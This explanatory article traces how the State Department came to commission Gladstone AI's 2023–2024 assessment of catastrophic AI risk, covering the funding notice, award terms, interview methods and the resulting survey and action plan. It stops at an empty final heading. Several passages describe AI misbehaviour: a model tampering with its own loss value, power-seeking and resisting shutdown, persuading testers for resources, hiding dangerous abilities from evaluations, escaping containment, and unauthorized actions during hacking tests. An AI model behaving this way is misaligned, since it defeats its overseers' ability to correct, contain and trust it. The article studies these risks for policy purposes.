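# How the State Department came to commission Gladstone AI's assessment of catastrophic AI risk

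## Why did a nonproliferation bureau want a study of AI?

In October 2022 the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation (ISN) invited proposals for an assessment of the proliferation and security risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Its funding notice, *Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research and Development (R&D) Safety and Security* (2022), offered $250,000 for the work. Gladstone AI, a four-person company that gave government employees technical briefings on AI, won the award. The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris wrote the assessment with Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official. They submitted a survey of the technology on 3 November 2023 and an action plan on 26 February 2024. The plan became public on 11 March.

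### The Bureau and the Fund

The Bureau worked against the spread of nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons. One of its offices, the Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund ("the Fund"), paid for the study and ran the competition. The Fund dates from 1994, and an archived State Department web page, *Office of the Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund*, describes its purpose as responding rapidly to nonproliferation and disarmament opportunities that are "unanticipated or unusually difficult".

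Congress appropriated $30 million for the Fund in each of the fiscal years 2016 and 2017, with no deadline for spending it, according to the State Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Office of Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund* (2019). A $250,000 study would have taken less than one percent of a year's appropriation at that level. The Fund had also interpreted its remit broadly long before AI came up. In 2004 the GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that some of the Fund's activities were lawful but seemed to go beyond the urgent, unanticipated events that appropriations committees and the Secretary of State had said it was for.

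The Fund was able to pay for a study of AI, but why anyone there wanted one is harder to document. The closest thing to an official rationale is in a later State Department funding notice, *Increasing Cyber and Physical Security of Global Artificial Intelligence Research and Development*, which the Fund issued in the spring of 2024. In it, officials gave two reasons for treating AI as a weapons problem. AI could rapidly spread technical information about weapons of mass destruction, and someone could divert AI systems, models or expertise to strengthen the weapons capabilities of malicious actors. On this view, an AI model is a dual-use item, like a fermenter or a precision machine tool, that most people would use harmlessly but that is worth guarding because some could use it to develop weapons.

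The Fund has kept the same focus. In a late 2024 notice, the State Department applied the Fund's mission to the use of AI in chemistry and biology. By June 2026, the Fund was part of a Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation and was again inviting proposals on misuse, under the State Department's *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular Models*.

These notices are weak evidence about 2022, though. The Fund was taking questions on the earliest of them until 19 April 2024, a few weeks after Gladstone's action plan came out, so its officials may have taken some of the reasoning from the study they had paid for.

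### Weaponization, loss of control and misalignment

The dual-use argument also covers only part of what the Bureau asked for. In the 2022 notice, the State Department told applicants to address "both intentional and accidental negative outcomes including misalignment". Theft of a model by a hostile state is a recognizable nonproliferation worry, but misalignment is a term from AI safety research for what an AI system might do without any malicious person behind it.

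Gladstone built its work on the same division. Weaponization risk is the risk that people deliberately use AI to cause mass harm. *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2023) lists under this heading mass cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns, autonomous robots, psychological manipulation, weapons uses of biological and materials science, additive manufacturing (3D printing), and the subversion of supply-chain controls. The last of these is among the AI risks closest to a nonproliferation office's daily work.

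Loss of control is the risk that an AI system escapes human efforts to contain it. Gladstone AI traced this risk to misalignment, a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers intended, and split the problem in two. Outer alignment means writing down a goal that would be safe for an arbitrarily capable system to pursue. Inner alignment means getting the system to pursue the goal its developers wrote down. In Gladstone's example of an inner failure, developers train a language model to predict the next word, measure its errors, and store the result as a number. The model might internalize the aim of making that number small, and for a capable enough model the best way to do so could be to break into the server and change it.

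A system with the wrong goal could become uncontrollable through what the field calls power-seeking. A system cannot pursue any goal once it is switched off, and it usually pursues its goal less well with fewer resources. A competent optimizer therefore has a reason to resist shutdown and gather resources, almost whatever its goal is. Harris and colleagues held that developers could still correct the systems of 2023 only because those systems had limited capabilities. They also quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's head of AI, who objected that one would have to be very stupid to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards. They replied that companies already train their models on open-ended measures, which a system can always improve further, and have no economic incentive to stop.

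The action plan, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), argued that the spread of AI capabilities "serves to amplify both risks", misuse and loss of control. The more organizations hold a powerful system, the more chances there are for either to happen. Harris, Harris and Beall were most concerned with frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They defined these as organizations building cutting-edge, general-purpose AI whose research aims at, or could plausibly lead to, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that outperforms humans across all economically and strategically relevant domains. The argument gives a nonproliferation bureau a reason to care about accidents as well as attacks, but the contractors wrote it after the award, so it doesn't show whether officials already reasoned this way in 2022.

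### Gladstone and its founders

Jeremie Harris trained as a physicist and worked on quantum mechanics before he turned to startups. His first company was SharpestMinds, a marketplace for technical mentorship in AI, according to Penguin Random House's author page, *Jeremie Harris*. He and his brother Edouard ran an AI company that went through the startup incubator Y Combinator while Sam Altman, later the head of OpenAI, was in charge there. Beall brought the government experience, having been the first director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. He had also worked at Amazon Web Services, according to his faculty biography, Thunderbird School of Global Management's *Mark Beall*. He was Gladstone's chief executive when the firm was courting the Bureau, but left to start a political action committee before the action plan came out.

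Published accounts differ on when the three founded the firm. VentureBeat put it in 2022. The introduction to GZERO Media's interview with Jeremie Harris, *Avoiding extinction*, puts it a year before the commission, which makes it 2021. The dates differ because two companies are registered. HigherGov, a database of federal contractors and grantees, lists Gladstone AI USA, Inc., a Virginia corporation founded on 7 October 2021 (*Gladstone Ai Usa*), and Gladstone.AI, Inc., a Delaware corporation founded on 23 August 2022 (*Gladstone.Ai*). It gives Alexandria, Virginia, as the headquarters of both.

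The 2021 founding date matters for the commission because the Virginia company registered for federal contracts and assistance eight days later, so it could take government money a year before the Bureau offered any. The Delaware company did not register until March 2023. VentureBeat's date may refer to the second incorporation.

### From the first briefings to the call for proposals

The brothers say that OpenAI's language model GPT-2 gave them their first doubts in 2019, and that its successor, GPT-3, alarmed them in 2020. GPT-3 had more than ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as any earlier language model, and it could do many tasks after seeing only a few examples. Its performance suggested that developers could make AI more capable just by building bigger models and training them on more data with more computing power. Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat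 that GPT-3 had in effect supplied "a 'slope' and a 'y-intercept'", meaning the rate of progress and the point it had already reached. The brothers argued to governments that if capability rises predictably with investment, officials can prepare for dangerous systems before anyone has built them. They checked the idea with researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and elsewhere, left their company, and spent about a year on safety research and on briefing defense and national security leaders in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom.

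TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, published the day the action plan became public, is the main source for what happened next. The Harrises had been briefing the US government since 2021. By their account, officials at many of the earliest briefings agreed that the risks were significant but said the responsibility lay with some other team or department. In late 2021, the brothers said, Gladstone finally found an arm of the government that had this responsibility, the Bureau. Some of its teams had an interagency mandate to address risks from emerging technologies, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Jeremie Harris and Beall briefed the Bureau, and in October 2022 it issued its call for proposals.

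Harris told the story a little differently to GZERO Media. He said that a year before ChatGPT's release "we happened upon a team at the State Department" that recognized the importance of scaling and decided to commission an assessment. The dates match TIME's version, in which the search ends at an office with the right mandate. In Harris's version, it ends, partly by luck, with people who already understood the importance of scaling or soon did. Both accounts may be true, but the difference affects how much of the request to credit to the firm. The team might have wanted a study even without Gladstone if it already took scaling seriously. If it learned about scaling from Harris and Beall, it was commissioning research into a problem as its likely bidder had described it.

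According to TIME, the study was meant to inform a decision on whether to add AI to the list of risks the Bureau monitors. That would explain why the request was so broad, since an office deciding whether to take on a new subject needs a general assessment before it can use advice on a particular export rule or treaty. However, the public summary of the funding notice does not mention this decision, and the State Department did not respond when TIME asked about the outcome.

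Nearly all of this account comes from the Harrises. TIME explicitly named them as its source for the early referrals and the discovery of the Bureau. It reported the later briefings by Harris and Beall without naming a source or giving dates. TIME, GZERO Media and VentureBeat did not quote any State Department official on how the commission arose, and the Department did not respond to several requests from TIME for comment on the report.

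The documents support the outline at a few points. Gladstone existed in Virginia by October 2021, in time to find the Bureau late that year, and the notice came out when the Harrises say it did. The word "misalignment" in the notice may also fit their account. The brothers told VentureBeat that they had been teaching senior national security officials about weaponization and loss of control since about a year before ChatGPT came out. If the notice's drafters had taken such a course, that would explain why a weapons office paired deliberate misuse with misalignment in a funding notice. They could also have met the term elsewhere, since AI safety researchers had used it for years.

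### The Advisory Board's study

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two days after the Bureau stopped taking applications, so the public excitement that followed could not have prompted the request. The Bureau reported to Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary for arms control and international security, who had also requested a study of AI. She asked the State Department's International Security Advisory Board, a panel of independent experts, for that study on 18 October 2022, eight days before the Bureau's funding notice appeared.

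The Board had a different task, which was to study how AI and related technologies affect arms control, nonproliferation and verification, according to Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster* (2023). This meant looking at how AI changes work the Department already did, for better as well as worse. In its 68-page report, which its chair Edwin Dorn sent with a letter of 31 October 2023, the Board said AI could help analysts spot early signs of a secret nuclear weapons program. It also warned that AI was likely to lower the barriers to developing biological and chemical weapons, and that existing controls left gaps, for instance where a hostile state rents computing power through the cloud. The Bureau, by contrast, had asked about dangers arising from AI research and development itself, including accidents and misalignment. Nextgov's account of the Board's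 findings includes nothing about AI systems that escape their developers' control.

Jenkins's request makes it harder to credit Gladstone alone with bringing AI to the Department's attention. It shows interest in AI and weapons at the level above the Bureau in the same month, and no public account connects it to the firm. The Bureau's request added misalignment, and the Harrises' claim to influence is more plausible there. Gladstone later called its study the "first-ever" assessment of the dangers that weaponized AI and misaligned AI pose for proliferation and security, in a passage reproduced in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI*. But the Board received its assignment eight days before the Bureau asked for proposals, and finished almost four months before Gladstone delivered the action plan, so "first-ever" can be true, at most, of the work on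 misaligned AI.

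## What did the State Department ask for, and on what terms?

The Bureau made its request in a Notice of Funding Opportunity, a public document that US agencies use to invite applications for a grant or similar award. The State Department posted notice SFOP0009226 on 26 October 2022 and accepted applications until 28 November. It planned to make a single award of at most $250,000 and did not require applicants to contribute their own money.

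The Department wanted a "comprehensive assessment" of the proliferation and security risks of advanced AI, including misalignment. It was particularly concerned with risks during research and development, when both deliberate and accidental harm can begin inside an AI company before it releases a product.

Harris and colleagues later noted in the survey that when a lab starts testing a newly trained model, more people get access to it, so someone is more likely to steal or leak it. A capable enough model might also persuade its testers to give it resources it shouldn't have. But they rated training the least risky stage of a model's life and testing only moderately risky, below every way of making a model available to users. They saw most of the danger coming later than the stage the Department had stressed.

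The public listing contains only a summary of the request. The Department put the full scope of work in section II of the solicitation, a separate document, and told applicants that it preferred proposals covering all of it. The summary leaves basic questions open, such as what "advanced AI" means. In the survey, Harris and colleagues used the term for systems that can do many distinct tasks without specific training on each, including ChatGPT and its rivals, but this was the contractors' definition, written a year later.

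The Department may not have asked for policy advice at all. The summary mentions an assessment of risks but no recommendations. Gladstone delivered both an assessment and a plan for the whole US government, which included a new regulatory agency and new international bodies. Officials may have requested such a plan in section II, or Gladstone may have offered it in its proposal. The only clue is in the action plan's bibliography, where Harris and colleagues cite their survey as "Deliverable 2". This suggests that the firm was working through a numbered list of outputs, but it doesn't show who wrote the list.

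### Who could apply, and how the Fund might have chosen

The State Department invited US-based nonprofits, educational institutions and for-profit organizations to apply in the text of the notice. One field in the listing, however, limits eligibility to nonprofits with 501(c)(3) status, the US tax exemption for charities, and excludes institutions of higher education. Read literally, that field would have ruled out Gladstone AI USA, which HigherGov lists as a for-profit corporation with no tax exemption. The field is probably a clerical error, since it also excludes the universities that the Department invited.

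The listing for the Fund's spring 2024 AI competition has a similar mismatch. In the listing, the State Department gave a cooperative agreement as the only instrument and expected to make one award. The full notice also allowed the Fund to use a grant and to split the money into several smaller awards. The fields in these listings are therefore a rough guide to the terms, and the full notice is better where it is available.

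Applicants in 2022 had 33 days to apply. In spring 2024 the Fund allowed 60 days and warned that registering to receive federal money could take four to eight weeks. If registration was as slow in 2022, an unregistered organization that first heard of the competition from the notice would have struggled to apply in time. Gladstone's Virginia company had been registered for a year, and the firm had already briefed the Bureau. Universities and established think tanks with federal funding would also have been registered, so the short window would mainly have kept out newcomers.

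The listing and the press accounts of the commission leave out how many organizations applied, who they were and how the Fund scored them. It isn't possible to tell whether Gladstone beat a strong field or was the only bidder. The criteria for 2022 are missing as well, but the Fund published its criteria for the spring 2024 competition:

| Criterion (2024 competition) | Weight | What the Fund looked for |
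|---|---|---|
| Technical understanding | 30% | An informed analysis of the problem, and deep knowledge of the AI development community |
| Proposed activities | 20% | A clear plan that met the project's objectives and had nonproliferation benefits |
| Organizational capability | 10% | The resources and experience to do the work |
| Budget | 20% | Realistic and reasonable costs |
| Past performance | 20% | The applicant's record on grants and cooperative agreements over five years |

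These weights come from a later competition, which offered $2 million for workshops and a pilot of security measures at an AI developer outside the United States. The Fund may have judged a written study differently. If it used similar weights in 2022, they would have hurt Gladstone in one way and helped it in another. The firm was about a year old, so it could not have had much of a record of past awards. But its founders' contacts with AI researchers and their briefings for officials were close to what the Fund later meant by technical understanding, the criterion with the most weight.

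The price was low by the standards of the Fund's later work on AI. In late 2024, after the $2 million competition, the State Department offered $4 million for projects on AI models used in chemistry and biology, and it offered the same amount again in 2026. The 2022 award was capped at $250,000 and may have been smaller, because applicants could ask for less. For a study with three authors, the full amount would have come to about $19,000 a month over the thirteen months that Gladstone says it spent on the action plan.

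### Contract, grant or cooperative agreement?

The State Department's notice was not for a federal contract as US law defines the term. TIME described the study as part of "a federal contract worth $250,000", which is reasonable in everyday English, where any binding agreement to do work for money is a contract.

Since 1978, Congress has distinguished between procurement contracts, grants and cooperative agreements. The current rules are in the U.S. Code's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021), and an agency applying them has to answer up to two questions. The first is what the agreement is mainly for. If the main purpose is to acquire property or services for the government's direct benefit or use, the agency must use a procurement contract. If it is to give the recipient money or something else of value to carry out a public purpose that a federal law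 authorizes, the agreement is a form of assistance.

When an agency provides assistance, it uses a cooperative agreement if it expects to take a substantial part in the work, and a grant if it does not. An agency buying a training course for its own staff would use a procurement contract. An agency paying a university to study a disease would normally use a grant, or a cooperative agreement if its own scientists will help run the project.

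In its 2022 notice, the State Department announced a competition for "assistance awards" in the form of a cooperative agreement. Harris and colleagues wrote on the survey's title page that a State Department grant had funded the work. The two descriptions are close, since people often use "grant" for both grants and cooperative agreements. The listing itself has "Cooperative Agreement" in one field and an expectation of "one grant" in another. The Fund also listed a cooperative agreement as the only award type in its notices of late 2024 and 2026, so this seems to be its usual instrument.

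Gladstone most likely received a cooperative agreement and loosely called it a grant. It could also have received a grant in the strict sense, if the full solicitation allowed for one as the spring 2024 notice did. A procurement contract is much less likely. HigherGov labels Gladstone AI USA a "federal contract recipient", but it shows no contract and no amounts for contracts or grants.

The Department's choice is still somewhat odd. TIME reported that the Bureau wanted the study to inform its own decision about monitoring AI. If so, it was paying for something close to a service for the government's direct use, for which the U.S. Code prescribes a procurement contract. The action plan's title page also describes the document as "produced for review by" the State Department, which sounds more like work for a client than research the government was supporting.

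The Department could reply that the main purpose was public, to improve understanding of a new proliferation risk, and that its own use of the findings was secondary. The Fund's spring 2024 notice explicitly required projects to benefit the global public and US allies. The summary of the 2022 notice has no such language and doesn't give the Department's reasons for choosing assistance. The word "deliverable" doesn't help decide the matter either, because in 2024 the Fund also required assistance applicants to specify their deliverables.

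Because the award was a cooperative agreement, officials expected to be substantially involved in Gladstone's work, but there is no record of what they did. The spring 2024 notice gives some idea of how the Fund managed its awards. Recipients had to meet its staff before starting and submit a draft work plan within 30 days of the award. The Fund would review the plan, and recipients had 15 days to make the changes it wanted. After that, they had to submit quarterly progress and financial reports and copies of everything they produced. The Fund set these conditions for both grants and cooperative agreements, so they are closer to a minimum than to a description of substantial involvement.

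### When did the Department commission the study?

Published accounts differ on whether the State Department commissioned the assessment in October or November 2022. Gladstone gave the date as October in a statement reproduced by beSpacific, while TIME and GZERO Media reported November. VentureBeat reported that work on the action plan began in October.

The Department asked for proposals in October. It had not chosen anyone yet, so "commissioned" is accurate for that month only if it means that the Department decided to have such a study done. TIME's date of November is harder to explain. Applications closed on November 28, which left the Fund two days of the month to read the proposals, pick a winner and sign an agreement. TIME attributed its account to public records, and the only November date in the notice is the application deadline, so TIME may have taken its date from there.

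If VentureBeat's version were literally true, Gladstone would have started on the study before the competition had closed. The date more likely refers to the notice or to the firm's work on its application.

An award in early 2023 fits the other evidence better. HigherGov dates the most recent federal award to Gladstone AI USA to 11 January 2023, 44 days after the deadline. That would have been quick but possible by the timetable the Fund gave applicants in spring 2024, when it told them to expect a first decision within 90 days of the deadline and gave those it selected another 30 days to submit a full application. The January date also fits the length of the project. Harris and colleagues wrote that they developed the action plan, which is dated 26 February 2024, over thirteen months. That puts the start in late January 2023, about two weeks after the award listed in the database. The deadline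 was fifteen months before the plan's date, and the notice was sixteen months before it.

This is an inference, and the January award could be an unrelated piece of government work, because HigherGov gives no agency, amount or type for it. Gladstone had other government customers. Sweetspot's *GLADSTONE.AI, INC*, an entry in a directory of federal contractors, shows three awards to the firm's Delaware company totaling $1,286,000, with the Air Force as the only agency.

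Sweetspot lists no State Department money among the Delaware company's awards, but it counts contract obligations and might leave out a cooperative agreement. The Delaware company had not yet registered for federal awards in January 2023, so if the Department made its award then, the Virginia company is the more likely recipient. The title pages of the survey and the action plan don't show which company it was, because both give the organization as "Gladstone AI Inc.", which doesn't exactly match either company's registered name.

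Readers can check all this on USAspending, the government's public database of federal awards. An entry for the Gladstone award would normally give the recipient's legal name, the type of agreement, the amount and the start date.

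## How was the research done, and what did it produce?

Harris and colleagues spent thirteen months on the action plan and talked to more than 200 people, or about fifteen a month. The three authors also wrote 375 pages across the survey and the plan. If they received the full $250,000, they had at most $1,250 for each person they talked to, and that also had to cover the writing.

### Who the authors consulted

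Harris and colleagues write in the plan's executive summary that they talked to officials of the American, British and Canadian governments, the big cloud companies, AI safety organizations, specialists in computing and security, and "formal and informal contacts" at the frontier labs. They don't say how many people were in each group, so the 200 could be mostly officials or mostly lab employees. CNN's article on the report, Egan's *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* (2024), adds experts on weapons of mass destruction and top executives of AI companies. Gladstone told CNN that it had spoken to technical and leadership teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic.

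The formal contacts were probably people the labs put forward, and the informal ones were probably employees who spoke privately. Edouard Harris wrote on Twitter that he wanted both because talking to the labs' policy staff and leaders wasn't enough to get at the truth. He said many of the technical researchers were far more worried than their employers let on in public. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) quoted the thread in *On the Gladstone Report*.

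Neither the list nor the accounts of the interviews in TIME, CNN and VentureBeat mention academics as a group. Some of the "security and computing experts" may well have been professors, but nothing suggests that the authors made a point of including academics. They used academic work mainly in written form. The survey cites at least 180 sources, which Harris and colleagues describe as mostly peer-reviewed papers and well-regarded research that had not been peer reviewed, with some blog posts. They defended this mix by arguing that private labs drive progress in AI and often publish their results without outside review.

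Open-source developers are also missing from the list, although the plan would have harmed them. TIME reported that it urged the authorities to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights (the learned numbers that make a model work), possibly with jail for violations. Gladstone did consult Meta, which released its models' weights, so it probably heard some of the case for openness.

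### What people at the labs told them

Harris and colleagues used the interviews mainly to describe what goes on inside companies that outsiders can't inspect. They quoted or paraphrased employees without naming them or their companies. TIME covered this part of the plan in a companion article, Perrigo's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (2024). One employee worried about a "lax approach to safety" at a lab that did not want to slow its work on more powerful systems. Another thought their lab's containment measures were too weak to stop an AGI from escaping, even though the lab expected to build one soon. In a passage of the plan quoted by CNN, a third person feared that a particular next-generation model could "break democracy" through its powers of persuasion if a company released it openly.

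Labs use evaluations to check whether a model has dangerous abilities. A developer that knows the questions in advance can train a model to give reassuring answers. According to the plan, this is easier than removing the dangerous behavior, so a model may pass because it has learned to hide what it can do. The most useful remark for a regulator came from an expert with "direct knowledge" of one lab's practices, who told Gladstone that the lab was gaming its evaluations in this way. The labs did not immediately respond to Perrigo's requests for comment.

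In their November 2023 survey, Harris and colleagues gave their own assessment that many frontier labs could not resist a sustained campaign by a state to steal their intellectual property. Their February 2024 plan made almost the same claim in almost the same words, but attributed it to the labs' employees, as the "private judgment of many of their own technical staff". Harris and colleagues may have interviewed more employees in between, or the first version may already have rested on interviews they chose not to mention. The second version is stronger evidence, since a lab's own engineers should know its defenses better than a consultant does, but "many" could mean five people or fifty.

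The interviews play a much smaller part in the survey. Researchers at large technology companies told the authors that worries about public opinion and regulation heavily influenced decisions to release models. The authors also heard concerns that company lawyers were preventing researchers from mentioning catastrophic risks in their papers. Researchers at frontier labs said that hedge funds had tried to recruit their technical staff in early 2023, with salaries well into the millions of dollars. The authors used this to support their view that some hedge funds had the money and talent to build powerful AI with few controls. The recruiting is a fairly good sign that the funds were interested in AI, but it reveals little about what they were building.

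### The estimates of 4% to 20%

In December 2023, after submitting the survey, Gladstone asked AI experts at frontier labs for their personal estimates of the chance that an AI incident would lead to "global and irreversible effects" in 2024. The answers ranged from 4% to 20% and drew more attention than any other figures from the research. Gladstone warned in the plan that the estimates were informal and probably subject to significant bias, Egan reported.

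Edouard Harris also wrote in his thread that Gladstone had polled only "a handful" of researchers. With so few answers, an average would have meant little, and a range was about all they could provide.

It also isn't clear what the researchers were estimating. In Harris's thread, the question was about the chance of ending up "on a path to a catastrophic AI outcome" during 2024. A person could believe that the labs were already on such a path without expecting any visible harm that year. Mowshowitz pointed out that even the result of an election could have global and irreversible effects. He would have called 4% to 20% "crazy high" as the chance of an existential catastrophe in a single year, but his own estimate was near the bottom of that range for events that killed at least 1,000 people or did $200 billion in damage.

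No such AI disaster happened in 2024, but this hardly tests the estimates, because even the most worried respondent thought there was an 80% chance that the year would pass without one. Under the "path" wording, a year without a disaster could not settle the question.

### Was the sample representative?

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the AI company Cohere, declined to comment on the plan but told VentureBeat that a post on X summed up his view. VentureBeat presumed he was objecting that the survey was unscientific. Someone else commented under the post that "you could get more representative data than this with a twitter poll."

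The objection is right that the sample was skewed toward worried researchers. Many of the researchers came forward themselves and asked for anonymity, according to Edouard Harris, and worried employees have more reason to do this than contented ones. Jeremie Harris told Perrigo that the project had become "a de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their organizations would avoid catastrophe. That reputation will attract many people with doubts. The brothers' existing contacts probably skewed the sample the same way. Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that he and Edouard had been passing on reports from safety researchers at the labs to policymakers since before ChatGPT.

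The authors then chose which remarks to publish. Mowshowitz, who already agreed with most of their picture of the risks, called the stories about labs' poor preparation for loss of control "anecdata". The stories came from three people out of about 200, and a skeptic could reasonably assume they were the three most worried. He wanted to know what percentage of those asked thought their lab was unprepared. Gladstone could easily have published that figure. It would not have represented all lab employees, but it would have shown whether the quoted remarks were typical of the people the authors met.

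Edouard Harris wrote that the team had no preconceptions and "went in looking for reasons to change our minds". Even if that is true, the team could still have interviewed an unusual group of people.

Measuring how common a view is requires a different method. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed a defined population, researchers who had published at top AI venues, and received answers from 2,778 of them. Defining the population lets researchers calculate how many people did not reply and look for signs that they differ from those who did. The response rate was 15%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, so worried researchers may have been more willing to answer even this survey. Gladstone's interviews had no defined population or response rate, so readers cannot estimate the bias.

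But a large questionnaire would have been a poor way to find out what Gladstone wanted to know, because most people who publish AI papers have never seen a frontier lab's security arrangements. The plan also describes a lab testing autonomous agents without any monitoring, and one well-placed witness is enough to establish that, if the witness is right. The argument about evaluations doesn't depend on numbers either. If training can teach a model to hide a dangerous ability, regulators have a reason to keep their test questions secret even if no lab is cheating.

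The interviews are therefore decent evidence that certain problems existed and useful evidence of how they could arise. Because the interviewees are anonymous, nobody outside Gladstone can follow up with them or ask the lab for its side, which weakens the evidence. The interviews are also poor evidence of what "many" employees believe.

Better evidence of how many lab employees were concerned came in July 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow the pace of automated AI development, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories also selected themselves, and they were responding to the AI of 2026. The letter shows that concern inside the labs had by then spread far beyond a handful of informants, but not how widespread it was during Gladstone's research.

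### The survey

The survey is 128 pages long, but the main text takes up only the first 50. The bibliography is followed by a glossary, answers to common questions about alignment, an imagined scenario in which a misaligned AI causes a catastrophe, and a nontechnical primer on AI. The primer, which fills more than a third of the document, fits the firm's business of training officials.

The plan calls the survey "Deliverable 2", which implies that there was a Deliverable 1, but neither the plan's executive summary nor the survey mentions it. It may have been a work plan like the one the Fund required in its 2024 competition, which would have been of little public interest. This is a guess based on later rules, and Deliverable 1 could also have been substantial research that Gladstone never released.

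The survey's main finding was that AI systems would "plausibly" introduce risks on the scale of weapons of mass destruction within four years, through deliberate weaponization, accidents or loss of control. Harris and colleagues based this on the same scaling trend that had alarmed the brothers in 2020. The computing power behind the leading models was by then growing fourfold each year. They argued that dangerous abilities would also spread quickly, because the labs could not reliably keep states from stealing their models, openly released models trailed the best private ones by as little as nine months, and anyone who obtained a model could turn it into a weapon for a few hundred dollars.

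The growth in computing power was well documented, but the claim that it would lead to weapons was a forecast. The survey acknowledged that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at the next level of scale. Its timetable relied partly on the public and private views of lab researchers, some of whom worried that systems built in the next 12 to 36 months might be capable of catastrophic malware attacks or of helping to design bioweapons. The timetable therefore also depends partly on the interviews, which the survey rarely mentions. Some of the trouble it described arrived roughly on schedule. In September 2026, Fortune reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorized actions by their models during tests of hacking ability. Some of these actions had caused real harm or could have. They were far less serious than a weapon of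 mass destruction, but they were accidents during testing, a stage the survey had rated only moderately risky.

Gladstone AI put weaponization and misalignment ahead of other risks partly because both were already happening in mild forms and because better control over AI systems would also reduce ordinary accidents. It also had a diplomatic reason. Fear of an enemy's AI weapons encourages an arms race, but an AI that nobody can control also threatens the country that builds it, which gives rivals a reason to cooperate. This is a sensible argument to make to a foreign ministry, but it works only if the rivals also believe that misalignment is dangerous.

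### The action plan

Gladstone delivered the 247-page action plan to the State Department on 26 February 2024. TIME obtained a copy before the public release on 11 March. The plan has a 13-page executive summary, and Mowshowitz wrote that he had to request the full document.

Harris and colleagues organized their recommendations into five "lines of effort". In the first, the executive branch would stabilize the situation within one to three years by setting up an AI Observatory to track the field, imposing interim safeguards on developers, creating a task force to oversee them, and controlling exports of chips and other parts of the AI supply chain. The second would prepare the government for AI emergencies with training, warning indicators and contingency plans. The third would fund safety research and develop standards. In the fourth, Congress would create a Frontier AI Systems Administration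 with the power to license AI development, and would make companies and individuals civilly and criminally liable for harm. The fifth would extend the rules abroad through an international AI agency and supply-chain controls shared with allies.

The licensing scheme relies on the "AI breakout timeline", the time an actor would need to train a system from scratch that matches the current best. The term resembles "breakout time" in nuclear policy, which is how long a country would need to make enough material for a bomb. Under the plan, contingency planners would decide how much warning the government needs, and regulators would set limits on computing power to provide it. In a worked example, training an equivalent of GPT-4 would take 18 months under worst-case assumptions.

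The example caused confusion. Mowshowitz read the plan as banning training runs above 10^25 operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about twice that, so on his reading the most advanced models already on sale would have been illegal to build. TIME instead described the example as a limit just above GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Someone replying on behalf of the authors told Mowshowitz that all the numbers were illustrations and that the field was changing too quickly for them to recommend any. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but answered that people would treat the numbers as a proposal anyway. He had a point, since readers have little else by which to judge how strict the plan is.

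The survey is closer to the assessment the Department had requested. It covers proliferation, security and misalignment, and rates the risk at each stage of research and development. The plan is mostly about what the rest of the government should do. Only its fifth line of effort, which covers international agreements and controls on sensitive technology, is close to a nonproliferation bureau's ordinary work. The fourth would need an act of Congress. The executive summary lists sixteen actions, but none is about whether the Bureau should add AI to the risks it monitors, which is the decision TIME said the study was meant to inform.

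## How independent was the report, and what did the Department do with it?

"Commissioned by the State Department" means that the Department asked for the assessment, picked Gladstone to write it and paid for it, not that it agreed with the result. The headlines of TIME's article and Egan's article for CNN both put the government commission next to "extinction-level", so a casual reader could easily have mistaken the plan for an official warning.

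### What officials said about it

Both documents carry a disclaimer. On the survey's title page, Harris and colleagues wrote that their conclusions "do not necessarily reflect" those of the State Department. On the plan, they left out "necessarily", extended the disclaimer to the whole US government and took responsibility for the contents. They may have wanted a firmer disclaimer on the document with the policy recommendations, or they may have just used a different template.

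The Department did not respond to TIME's questions. After the plan came out, an official confirmed to Egan that the Department had commissioned it, but stressed that it did not represent the government's views. The official's reason for the commission, which would justify almost any study of AI, was that the Department constantly assesses how AI fits with its goal of protecting US interests at home and abroad.

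White House spokesperson Robyn Patterson told Egan that President Biden's executive order on AI was the most significant action any government had taken on the technology's promise and risks. She said the administration would keep urging Congress to pass bipartisan legislation. In the remarks Egan quoted, she did not say whether the administration liked any of Gladstone's proposals.

Gladstone's most drastic recommendation went well beyond government policy. Greg Allen, who directed an AI center at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was setting thresholds of computing power above which developers faced extra monitoring and transparency rules. Gladstone wanted a threshold above which training a model would be illegal. Allen thought the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt this without some outside shock.

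### Could the Department have shaped the findings?

The disclaimers attribute the opinions to the authors, but a cooperative agreement gives officials a role in the work. The State Department described that role in the Fund's late 2024 notice on AI in chemistry and biology. The Fund would regularly advise the recipient on its methods and products "to ensure alignment with ISN and Administration priorities", help it choose whom to consult, review progress every quarter, and approve work before the next phase began. If the Fund managed Gladstone's award the same way, officials could have influenced both the interviews and the text.

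The plan suggests that Department officials didn't interfere much. It proposed outlawing large training runs and raised the possibility of jailing people for publishing model weights. The Biden administration was not trying to do either, so officials who insisted on its priorities would have had trouble approving the plan. The Department could still have influenced which questions Gladstone asked.

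### Gladstone's own interests

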